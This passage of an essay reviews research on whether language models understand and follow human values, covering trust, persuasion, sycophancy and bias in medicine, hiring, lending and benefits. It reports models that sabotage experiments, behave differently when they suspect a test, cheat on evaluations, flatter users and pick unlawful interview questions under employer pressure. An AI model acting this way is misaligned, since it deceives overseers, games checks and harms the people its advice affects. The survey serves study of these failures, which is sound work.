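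A rise in test recognition from 2% to 20.6% would not explain a drop in misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%. Even if a model never misbehaved when it recognised a test, that rise would cut the measured rate by only about a fifth. Most of the improvement from deliberative alignment would then be real, unless the model also recognised many tests without writing that it had, which researchers cannot count.

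Recognising a possible test can also go along with worse behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment most often, and it also wrote most often that the scenario might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be judged, or badly because it expects no consequences.

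### How often it happens

The cases show that models can break rules they can state, sometimes after writing that the act is wrong, and that the newest systems still do it. They don't show that knowing the rules has no effect, since prohibitions and training on reasons both reduced misconduct. The rate of misconduct depends heavily on opportunity, so the cases don't give a single figure. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5% of those OpenAI had launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for at least four hours took part. Most of the others never had the same chance to join, so their abstention is weak evidence of what they would have done.

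A score of zero doesn't rule out misconduct either. A model that misbehaves in 14% of runs still has about a 5% chance of showing no misconduct in 20 runs (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model with a clean record in one of the scenarios by Lynch and colleagues could therefore still misbehave too often to be trusted with access to a bank account.

No study here measures how often models in ordinary use break rules they can state. In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no real-world case of agentic misalignment. Lynch and colleagues have since pointed to an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, although that alone doesn't show that the agent knew it was doing wrong. If an agent broke the daughter's rules as often as o3 cheated on METR's tests, it would do so about 7 times in 1,000 jobs at the rate for the first set of tasks, and about 300 times at the rate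 for the second. Neither rate predicts how an agent would handle her father's bills. Predicting that would require tests of the same job, with the same permissions and temptations.

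## How value understanding relates to capability and trust

An adviser can understand what people value and still be unable to help them, or be very able and not understand them. The *ValueDCG* paper illustrates this with a local council that wants to extend its public library and asks three language models for advice:

- The survey adviser proposes extensive surveys of residents, so that the extension suits every group.
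- The technology adviser recommends digital and self-service systems to cut costs, which leaves out residents who have no access to the technology or prefer printed books.
- The unsure adviser thinks everyone should have a say but admits that it doesn't know how to arrange this.

Zhang and colleagues judge the survey adviser and the unsure adviser harmless because both understand what the residents value. They judge the technology adviser neither helpful nor harmless, although it is capable.

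The example doesn't establish that understanding makes an adviser harmless. The unsure adviser does no damage mainly because it proposes nothing. The technology adviser may know that some residents can't use the machines but rank the savings higher, in which case it lacks adherence rather than understanding. We can't tell from a single reply which it lacks. The name of the value is also doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues use "power" to mean an equal say for all residents, which is closer to universalism on Schwartz's list.

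### Capability, understanding and adherence

Adding adherence gives eight combinations, although all three properties come in degrees. "Able" here means the system can devise a plan that works and get people to adopt it.

| Able | Understands | Adheres | What the library adviser does | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Surveys residents and designs the extension around their answers | Low |
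| Yes | Yes | No | Tells each group what it wants to hear and pushes through a plan that suits a contractor | Very high, and hard to notice |
| Yes | No | Yes | Follows every consultation rule, then removes the staffed desk because no rule mentions it | High where the rules run out |
| Yes | No | No | Cuts costs and ignores the complaints | High, but easier to notice |
| No | Yes | Yes | Wants everyone heard but can't say how | Low |
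| No | Yes | No | Flatters the council, but its plans don't work | Moderate |
| No | No | Yes | Repeats the consultation rules | Low |
| No | No | No | Gives useless advice | Low if people see that it is useless |

A system that doesn't understand a value can follow it only as far as someone has turned it into rules. Rules can be enough for a narrow job, such as paying bills under a spending limit.

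Greater capability raises the stakes of whatever is missing. Suppose that 90% of an adviser's plans serve the residents and 10% harm them, that a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one costs k, and that the council carries out a fraction f of the plans. The expected benefit per plan is

f · (0.9 − 0.1k)

Let f be 0.05 for a clumsy adviser and 0.8 for a capable one. If a bad plan does 5 units of harm, the clumsy adviser's benefit is 0.02 and the capable one's is 0.32, so the capable adviser is 16 times as useful. If a bad plan does 20 units of harm, the benefits are −0.055 and −0.88, so the capable adviser does 16 times as much damage. A capable adviser may also make fewer bad plans, which could turn the loss into a gain. But we can't count on this without adherence, because a more capable system is also better at hiding its bad plans and recognising tests.

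Safety training might make a model's behaviour more benign while reducing its understanding of values such as self-direction and power. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the models' low scores on those two values in *ValueDCG*, but the scores alone don't establish the cause. Anthropic's experiments with training on reasons suggest instead that understanding and adherence improve together.

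### What else a model can do with knowledge of people's values

Understanding values is partly a capability, though bigger models don't always recognise values better. Suppose a model has worked out that the daughter is afraid for her father and ashamed of wanting her life back. It could use this to give better advice, by raising respite care before she has to ask. It could also use it to sell her a place in an expensive care home, to tell her that she is a devoted daughter whatever she decides, or to write reassuring reports about a carer who never turns up. The model would get the same score on a test of value understanding in all four cases.

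*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on persuasion. In its first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best could win up to £1,000. Including a fourth experiment on donations, the study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

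| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows pool all three experiments.

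In the donation experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for this charity for years increased the average by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from the amount of information it gives rather than insight into people's values. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion very well across the groups of persuaders, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, open questions or the other person's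 values did no better than those who relied on facts. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade with information, so the study doesn't show what a model could do by appealing to values.

Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages written for a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but also a 2025 study that found only small effects. A model may therefore need little understanding of someone's values to change their mind.

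The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the AI may not be more persuasive than a sister or a family doctor. However, many people talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations.

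### Flattery

Knowledge of the user's values plays a clearer role in sycophancy. Agreeing with an opinion the user has just stated takes little insight, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models mirror political views that they have to infer from earlier conversations. Access to those conversations made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could infer the user's politics very accurately from them, its answers moved towards the user's views by a quarter to half a point on a rating scale, compared with cases where the model declined to guess. This is what we should expect if better understanding of a user makes flattery easier, though the result covers only two models, and people whose politics are easy to infer may differ in other ways.

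Sycophancy also affects moral advice. In the ELEPHANT benchmark, which *PARROT* (2025) summarises, 11 models answered 10,404 queries. They affirmed users far more than people did in advice settings, and they often endorsed incompatible moral claims. Such a model could endorse either the daughter's taking control or her father's refusal, depending on which of them asked.

Sycophantic advice does some harm even when nobody acts on it directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people who discussed personal disputes. Talking to a sycophantic model made them more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

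People also like sycophantic models. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), users in earlier experiments rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, had more trust in the models that gave them and considered those models less biased. If developers train on such ratings, they reward the model for using what it knows about users to please them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews early work in which larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often, so greater capability didn't remove the problem by itself.

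### How people rate models' moral advice

Felt trust is how trustworthy people consider a system to be. Models' moral advice does well on such ratings, at least when people don't know who wrote it. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by university students on almost every dimension. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the difference to style.

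Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. People rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. One weakness is that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

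Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using 20 columns that appeared after their model, GPT-4, was released. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style. In a pilot study, 187 people, including MBA students, academics and clergy, read the advice without knowing its source. Those who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among laypeople, at 59.6%. The expert panel chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but the panel was small and this result could easily be due to chance.

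In the main experiment, with 642 people, preferences depended on what participants knew:

- Before reading any advice, they wanted AI advice rather than a human expert's in 27.4% of dilemmas.
- When they read both pieces of advice with the sources named, they preferred the AI's in 46.8%.
- When they read both without the sources, they preferred the AI's in 53.7%.

The large rise after reading is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which advice was more useful. The smaller difference between named and hidden sources is easy to interpret because people judged the same texts. All these ratings measure how useful readers found the advice, not whether it was right, and readers can also find a flattering or merely well-written answer useful.

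People can also trust a system without intending to rely on it. In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) let people put moral questions to Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. People rated Delphi's moral competence and trustworthiness highly in both forms. But they wished it had justified its verdicts, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in future.

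Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found the opposite mismatch. They gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to your uncle for the $200 you agreed or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy overall than the AI, but the philosopher's advice influenced their answers no more than the AI's did.

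In a second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues had one version of the model give absurd advice at first. Asked about teammates who don't do their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower than a helpful one. But when both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, they changed participants' answers to a similar extent. How much people say they trust a model is therefore a rather poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

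### When reliance exceeds reliability

Warranted trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is at a given task. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how people can rely on a system too much even when it helps them overall.

A model makes 1,000 recommendations to people who care for elderly parents. It is right in 95% of the 800 routine cases and 60% of the 200 contested ones, such as whether to override a parent's refusal. A recommendation is right if the user would still endorse it after looking into all the facts. Users follow 90% of the recommendations of each kind, whether right or wrong. Otherwise they use their own judgement, which is right in 80% of routine cases and 75% of contested ones.

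| | Routine | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that users follow | 36 | 72 |
| Users' mistakes in total | 52 | 77 |
| Mistakes they would make without the model | 160 | 50 |

People rely too much on the model in contested cases, where they make 27 more mistakes than they would without it. These are only a fifth of the cases, but they contain two thirds of the wrong recommendations that people follow. In routine cases, people would do better if they always followed the model. Their overall reliance looks about right, because they follow the model 90% of the time and it is right 88% of the time.

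Users can easily miss this. The model may explain a contested recommendation as fluently as a routine one, and its good record on pills and appointments seems like a reason to trust it. Mistakes in contested recommendations also take longer to discover. If the model gets the time of an appointment wrong, the daughter finds out that day, but if it wrongly advises her to override her father, she may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

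### Do explanations help users catch mistakes?

A defender of explanations can reply that they are the remedy, because a user who sees the reasons can reject bad ones. Explanations also let her be convinced instead of merely deferring. Landes and colleagues cite philosophers who object to moral deference because it limits people's moral growth. Others care mainly about outcomes and think we should defer to whoever judges better. Even on that view, the daughter has to know when the model judges better than she does, and explanations might help her find out.

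They help only if explanations of right recommendations convince people more often than explanations of wrong ones. Let h be the chance that a user finds the explanation of a right recommendation convincing, and f the chance for a wrong one. In the contested cases above, the probability that a convincing recommendation is right is

0.6h / (0.6h + 0.4f)

If the model argues equally well for right and wrong recommendations, h equals f and the probability stays at 60%. The probability reaches 75%, the users' own accuracy, only when right recommendations convince them twice as often as wrong ones (h = 2f). Better writing can raise both h and f, which makes people more confident without helping them catch mistakes.

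The evidence suggests people catch absurd reasons but not subtle errors. In a third experiment by Landes and colleagues, recommendations with good reasons persuaded people no more than those with none, while absurd reasons may have made recommendations less persuasive. In the persuasion study, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

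These participants mostly had no strong reason to check anything. The daughter has more at stake, knows her father and can look things up, so she might do better. An explanation would help her most if it named a fact she can check that would change the advice. For example, "This assumes that a doctor has found him unable to manage his money" gives her something to verify, unlike a paragraph about dignity and safety.

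Hiding the source of the advice would help her less. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider the arguments before learning that an AI wrote them, though they acknowledge that this raises questions about manipulation. The delay would probably make people more willing to accept the advice without making it more reliable.

Developers could test a model's explanations by giving users a mix of right and wrong recommendations, with and without the explanations. If the explanations make users follow the right recommendations more often and the wrong ones less often, they support warranted trust. If users follow both more often, the explanations are only persuasive.

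## Value judgements in medicine, hiring, lending and public services

A critical domain is a field where errors seriously affect people's health, livelihood, rights or access to essential services. Decisions in these fields usually combine a prediction with a value judgement. For example, a doctor predicts how much a drug will help, and somebody has to judge whether the benefit is worth the side effects. A model can get the prediction right and still give bad advice because it overlooks a value, gives one the wrong weight or applies the wrong person's values.

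### Medicine

In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024), Yu, Healey and colleagues asked GPT-4 about growth hormone treatment for a 14-year-old boy who is short for his age with no known cause. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 in a test where American doctors consider anything above 10 normal and many other countries use 7. They asked from the perspectives of his doctor, his insurer and his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as an endocrinologist, and gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay when answering as an insurance representative.

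The example shows that whoever writes the prompt can choose the values behind the advice, and a patient who never sees the prompt can't tell whose values those are. It is an illustration rather than an experiment, so it has no error rate. It also doesn't show that GPT-4's judgement about the boy changed, because the model was following an instruction to argue as an insurer.

Yu and colleagues recommend separating the probabilities of outcomes from the value people place on them. Suppose a boy is considering two years of daily injections to increase his height. Let p be the chance of a useful gain, g the value of that gain, and c the burden of the injections. Treatment is worthwhile if p · g > c. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 0.3 and c is 2. If the boy values the gain at 10, treatment is worthwhile to him (3 > 2). If his doctor values it at 4, it isn't (1.2 < 2). They disagree even though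 neither has made a medical mistake. The boy and his parents should largely decide how much the height matters, while the insurer has a legitimate say only in how to spend money that other patients also need.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured how models make such trade-offs. They used four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between the patient and others). Each of their 50 cases offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered it once. The researchers then estimated the weight w of each principle v from the choices:

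logit(pᵢ) = Σ wᵥ · Δᵢᵥ

pᵢ is how often someone chooses the first option in case i, and Δᵢᵥ records how much better that option serves principle v than the other does, on a scale from −2 to 2. They converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The models recognised the values at stake, and their explanations mentioned on average 86% of the values on each side. But they nearly always chose the same option when asked again, even though the physicians were often divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Eight models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 43.7%.

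Asking the same model again doesn't give a patient a second opinion if it repeats its answer, though repetition isn't a fault in itself, since a doctor would probably do the same. The exact weights are uncertain, because only six of the twelve models kept the same top priority when other physicians relabelled which principles each option served. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians was more stable.

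### Patients' own priorities

A good adviser should take patients' stated priorities into account. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) took two cases from the notes of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. He added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and asked four models to recommend a treatment and rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive it was.

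The models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (Basu also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't match his other figures.) Statements about autonomy had the least effect.

A small shift in advice can be correct if the patient needs roughly the same treatment whatever their priorities. Advice that doesn't move in the direction the patient asked for is more worrying. Where Basu had predicted a direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved that way every time, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first didn't help, and making it score each treatment against those values raised the number of correct shifts only from four out of eight to five. The study is a small pilot in which the models rated their own advice, so it is better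 evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is.

If the father in the earlier example becomes unable to state his priorities, his daughter should try to decide as he would have, under the standard of substituted judgement. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that relatives often predict wrongly and find the task very stressful. One proposal is to train a language model on the patient's digital records and ask it what he would want.

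*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) objects that if the records show what the father wanted, people can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible guess based on other people. One reply is that many weak hints scattered over thousands of messages might together show what he wanted, and no relative would have time to find them all. Even so, the daughter would need to see those messages, because she can't tell from the prediction alone whether it is based on evidence about her father or a stereotype of old men.

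### Scarce treatment

When two patients need the same kidney, the patients' own values can't settle who gets it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether models give a patient lower priority because of past behaviour. One patient has damaged his health, for instance by heavy drinking, and the other has not. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

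| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for his behaviour (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Deciding by behaviour is unfair (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Give the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most models chose at random between the patients. In most of the reasoning that Hosseini and colleagues examined, the models noted the patients' responsibility but set it aside in favour of equal treatment. The models also excused a patient who couldn't have known the risks, but this ignorance made little difference to the judgements of the people they were compared with.

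It isn't clear that the models were wrong. Medical ethicists disagree about whether behaviour should count, and a lottery between otherwise similar patients is a defensible policy. But the people responsible for allocating kidneys should decide whether to adopt it. A hospital that followed a model's advice could end up allocating kidneys by lottery without anyone having made that decision.

Models do not prefer lotteries in general, either. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked older models to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and found that the models rarely chose to flip a coin even when they could. When the models had to pick a patient, they went against the human majority in 0.24% to 6.19% of their choices, while people did so in 17.31% of theirs. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast in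 lottery use to their own scenarios, in which patients differed only in behaviour. A model's choices under one kind of scarcity are therefore a poor guide to its choices under another.

### Hiring

Hiring involves a judgement about what counts as merit. A requirement to lift heavy boxes will exclude more women than men, which may be justified for a furniture mover but not for a receptionist. *PopResume* (2026) explains that American law distinguishes disparities caused by genuine business needs from those with impermissible causes. The employer can decide what the job requires, but its preferences don't override applicants' claim to equal treatment.

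Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans, and the model decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they tested only one model from 2023.

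Llama-3.1-8B reached different decisions on the two applications in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points. A model with no average gap could still treat many individuals differently because of their names. A different decision doesn't prove that race was the reason, since names also differ in familiarity and length.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in the next. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated women as more qualified than identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave non-White candidates lower scores when the job advertisement contained coded exclusionary language. The bias came mainly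 from explicit demographic labels in the candidates' profiles, so it may be weaker for ordinary applications. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect the result about as much as the applicants' demographics do.

### When the employer asks for something unlawful

In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested whether models apply fairness rules when an employer pushes against those rules. They wrote 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful under American federal law, and had lawyers check them. Eighteen models each chose 25 of them for a job interview. A random selection would be 25% unlawful on average.

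When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. Nghiem and colleagues then added memos, such as a company policy requiring managers to assess certain personal matters, or a demand from the firm's insurer for staff without pre-existing conditions. This raised the share above 40% in the worst models. Newer OpenAI models chose unlawful questions much less often. With the insurance memo, such questions made up 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices, or about ten questions per interview, and 0.6% of GPT-5.4's, or about one question in every seven interviews.

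The low rate without memos doesn't prove that the models have learned the law, because many unlawful questions are also irrelevant to the job. But other versions of the prompt told the models to obey employment law, and the longest included excerpts from it. This reduced the violations without eliminating them, so a model may fail to apply a rule even when the prompt includes it. Human resources professionals also chose more unlawful questions under pressure, though several models did considerably worse.

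Part of the problem was recognizing which questions were unlawful. Some of the unlawful questions that models chose most often sound practical, such as "What are your childcare arrangements?" A model may not connect this question with sex discrimination even if it can explain why sex discrimination is wrong. But the questions were the same with and without the memos, so recognition alone can't explain why models chose more unlawful questions with them. The memos led the models to put the employer's wishes ahead of the applicants' rights.

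### Lending

A lender needs to predict who will repay, but the prediction doesn't determine who should get a loan. If the lender earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £4,500 on each default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90%. A cut-off set at that point leaves out the harm to applicants who are refused and to borrowers who can't repay. Lenders can reasonably decide how much financial risk to take, but they shouldn't be the only ones to decide what counts as fair treatment of applicants.

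*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests models on invented borrowers, job applicants and patients whose names suggest different groups. It measures how often changing the name reverses the decision and how far it moves the score. The second measure can reveal bias even when the decisions are the same. For example, if two borrowers who differ only in name score 82 and 74 and the pass mark is 70, both get the loan. If the lender raises the mark to 75, only one does. The benchmark is meant for screening models before use and doesn't replace checks on a lender's real applicants.

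Even a lender that ignores names has to choose between standards of fairness. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay it. In each group, a model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved and would default | 4 | 10 |
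| Approved in total | 76 | 55 |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are 76% for group A and 55% for group B. To approve 76 people in group B, the lender would have to make 21 more loans. Only five of the people it had refused would repay, so at least 16 of the new loans would go to people who default. It would then approve at least 52% of the likely defaulters in group B, compared with 20% in group A. If it instead cut group A's approvals to 55, it would refuse at least 17 more people who would have repaid.

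A cleverer model can't remove this conflict. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among those people, and f the approval rate among those who would default. The group's total approval rate is r · t + (1 − r) · f. If t and f are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by

(r_A − r_B) · (t − f)

The gap in approval rates between the groups is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or the model approves defaulters as often as repayers. Better prediction increases the difference between the approval rates for repayers and defaulters (t − f), which widens the gap between the groups. Credit-market research cited by Gao and colleagues similarly found that machine learning could improve accuracy while increasing disparities between racial groups.

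The choice depends on why the groups differ and on which mistakes do more harm. If group B repays less often because past discrimination left its members with fewer savings, the lender has a reason to accept more risk or offer smaller loans. But it also has a reason for caution if these borrowers would lose their homes by defaulting. A model could explain all of this perfectly and still lack the authority to decide. Meeting either standard also doesn't settle whether a policy is lawful. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that European courts look at all the circumstances and may find discrimination even when a system passes a fairness test.

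### Public services

Agencies that pay benefits must decide who bears the burden of proof when records are unclear. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, put it on recipients. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The software would average her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights and flag A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim. She would then have to disprove the debt, possibly with payslips from years before. In 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

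Robodebt didn't use a language model, and a model that understood fairness would have produced the same debts if officials had made it apply the same formula. It might have warned them that annual averages are a poor guide to fortnightly income. But the people affected mainly needed accurate records and an official who checked each debt before demanding payment.

Language models can introduce their own value judgements into such work. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a GPT-5 chat model to choose which of two patients should receive support. There were seven kinds of support, including a social worker's time, a grant for rehabilitation equipment and a hospital foundation's financial aid. The prompt stated that both patients had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit, but social details still had large effects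 across 30,618 choices. After correcting for the order of the patients, they estimated that the model would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise identical White one 80.7% of the time, and someone with a high-status job over a service worker only 30.5% of the time. The model also chose the patient listed first in 76.6% of cases.

The model also gave each patient a priority score, and Indigenous patients scored about 17 points higher out of 100 than White ones, even though the prompt made the patients' needs equal. Because the model had to choose someone, its choice might be defended as a tie-break in favour of people who are usually worse off, but a tie-break doesn't require unequal scores. An agency might adopt a policy of favouring disadvantaged groups after public debate, where the law allows it, but the model applied one that nobody had requested.

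Unequal access to appeals can also make a system unfair even if its error rate is the same for every group. According to *BABA-Bench* (2026), patients from households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a refusal of care. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 5% of claims from a richer group and 5% from a poorer one. If appeals correct 60% of these mistakes for the richer group and 20% for the poorer group, 2% of the richer group's claims and 4% of the poorer group's will remain wrongly refused.

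### What kind of failure is most common?

Some failures in these fields have nothing to do with values. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients, and none agreed with physicians closely enough to sort patients by urgency on its own. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) had models write letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The letters had strong medical content but weak administrative content. The researchers withheld each insurer's approval criteria because a tool in a doctor's office wouldn't normally have them.

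The table sorts the main findings by the kind of failure they show.

| Failure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the value | Unlawful interview questions that sound practical (Nghiem and colleagues) |
| It gives the value the wrong weight | Little weight on autonomy in four models (Chandak and colleagues), small responses to patients' priorities (Basu), race and status affecting who gets support (Gandhi and Balas) |
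| It follows the wrong party's values | Unlawful questions after memos from the employer (Nghiem and colleagues) |
| The cause is unrelated to the model's values | Unreliable triage, missing insurance criteria, Robodebt's averages |

In experiments, the most common failure is that models give a value the wrong weight, or at least a different weight from the people whose values should settle the matter. The models usually mention the relevant value, so testing whether they can recognise it would miss the problem. Wrong weights may not cause most of the harm in practice, though, because the experiments usually give the model all the facts and hold everything else equal, which rules out most failures caused by missing information or poor data. Robodebt suggests that such failures can do great damage in real use.

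The same bad decision can also have several explanations. Suppose a model rejects a woman because her CV has an unexplained two-year gap, which she spent looking after her father. The model may not recognise that caring for him has value, or it may recognise this but give more weight to continuous employment. It may be following the employer's dislike of gaps. Or it may have no information about why she stopped working and treat the missing explanation as a bad sign. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) lists turning uncertainty into suspicion among the faults it checks for in hiring systems. An auditor could add the reason for the gap to her CV and, in a separate test, remove the employer's instructions. If neither changed the decision, the most likely remaining explanation would be that the model gives caring for a parent too little weight, or none.

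## Whether value understanding should be a condition of deployment

A deployment condition is a requirement that a system must meet before anyone may release it or use it for a given purpose. Developers set conditions for releasing a model, and legislators set conditions for using one in fields such as hiring and lending. A useful condition stops systems that would do harm and allows those that wouldn't. It isn't obvious that a test of value understanding would do either, even though few people would want a hospital to rely on a system that doesn't understand consent.

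### What developers test before a release

The companies' own policies mainly cover dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Tests for dangerous abilities are designed to bring out the most a model can do. Developers typically run them during training as well as before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

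Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that was too quick to advise families to overrule their parents would not cause harm on that scale, and the harm would not be new, because relatives and lawyers already give such advice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also excludes persuasion from the tracked abilities and leaves it to other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so these criteria may change.

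Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, requires the company to publish a roadmap of planned safeguards and regular risk reports that outsiders review. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, this version would not require Anthropic to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

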